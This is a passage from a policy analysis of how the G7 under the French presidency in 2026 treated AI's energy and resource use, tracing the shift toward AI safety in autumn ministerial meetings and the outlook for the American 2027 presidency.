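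Even an outside proposal for Evian treated AI's electricity use mainly as a supply problem. Lee, also of the G7 Research Group, set out energy goals that included "reliable, affordable and secure electricity systems" able to meet demand from AI and data centres. The three texts contain no such commitment.

Macron did not mention AI's environmental impact in his statement to the press, just after the leaders had discussed AI with about a dozen heads of technology companies. He said that "we all want computing capabilities and data centres", and then that nobody could still ignore AI's impact "on our democracies and our societies". He also called for better regulation of the most advanced models and announced further work by ministers in September.

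### The autumn meetings

Ministers took up AI again in September, but the subject was safety. On 22 September, the Canadian minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken with G7 counterparts about setting up an international AI safety organisation, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 15 October, the G7 finance ministers agreed to rehearse their response to AI-driven cyberattacks, as The Straits Times reported in *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*.

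The digital ministers met online on 20 October, their first meeting since Paris according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (2026). The two agenda items were AI security and the protection of young people. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the meeting as a follow-up to both Paris and Evian. The ministers followed up only two of the four priorities from May, the two on which the declaration had announced discussions.

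On security, the ministers considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to serious incidents involving advanced models. In the part of the meeting on young people, which five guest countries joined, France proposed an international platform for research into online risks. Energy and resource use were not on the agenda.

France probably stopped pursuing the subject because AI safety had become more urgent. American resistance alone doesn't explain this, since France could have issued a chair's statement on resources without the United States, as it did on AI safety in October. Jiji Press attributed the October talks to growing concern about the misuse and unintended behaviour of advanced AI, and a government can press only so many disputes with Washington at once.

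France's next AI initiative, the Paris Call, followed the same pattern. It is a voluntary declaration that governments and AI companies made in November, and it covers risk management, accountability and warnings about serious incidents, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

The same report describes a separate Canadian agreement that is more relevant to what France had wanted in May. After public opposition to new data centres, Solomon, who had represented Canada in Paris, announced that leading AI companies would limit environmental and noise pollution from new sites and work with communities worried about water and electricity. The agreement is voluntary and applies only in Canada. But within six months of the Paris meeting, he had persuaded companies to accept responsibility, at least on paper, for a problem that the G7 declaration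 doesn't mention.

France hosted a G7 summit of competition authorities in Paris on 4 December on the "key inputs" into AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Energy may have come up again there as a question of competition, since the digital ministers had listed it among those inputs in May, along with computing power, data and talent. Suppose a region's grid has room for 500 megawatts of new data centres and one company reserves 400 of them. Its rivals may have to wait years for a connection, even if they have better models. A competition authority could reasonably investigate who gets the electricity, but the environmental effects of generating it are a separate matter.

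It is unclear whether anyone has updated France's overview of ways to measure AI's energy and resource needs since May, or whether new initiatives have reached the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, as France promised. A useful update would include figures from more companies than Google and Mistral.

### The American presidency in 2027

The G7 ministers ended the Paris declaration by welcoming the American presidency and looking forward to "continued cooperation". The United States does not seem to have published a programme for its presidency. As host, it can leave resource efficiency off the agenda without objecting to anything, and other members would then have to ask to put it back.

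The best guide to an American G7 is how the United States has run the G20, which it chairs in 2026. When Trump announced that the summit would take place at his resort in Doral, Florida, he said the agenda would include "limiting, eliminating the burdens of regulations", according to CBS News' *Trump announces plans to host 2026 G20 summit at his Doral resort*. Tiritilli contrasts the American priorities of growth and innovation with South Africa's theme for the previous year, "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability". The G20 technology ministers' statement from Chapel Hill in September left out AI's energy use, so the digital track of an American G7 could do the same.

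Tiritilli also argues that the other leaders have become more willing to adapt the G7 to Trump to keep the United States involved. If so, they may not press hard for a subject that France itself left off the agenda in October. They could still cite the Toronto work plan and ask the American chair what has happened to its promises on measurement and reporting.

If the American programme covers AI's energy use, it will probably focus on building power stations and protecting household bills, because the White House has taken up those issues at home. Britain should take over the G7 presidency in 2028 if the usual rotation holds. It endorsed the Coalition for Sustainable AI in 2025, so a British government that still held that view could put environmental impact back on the agenda.
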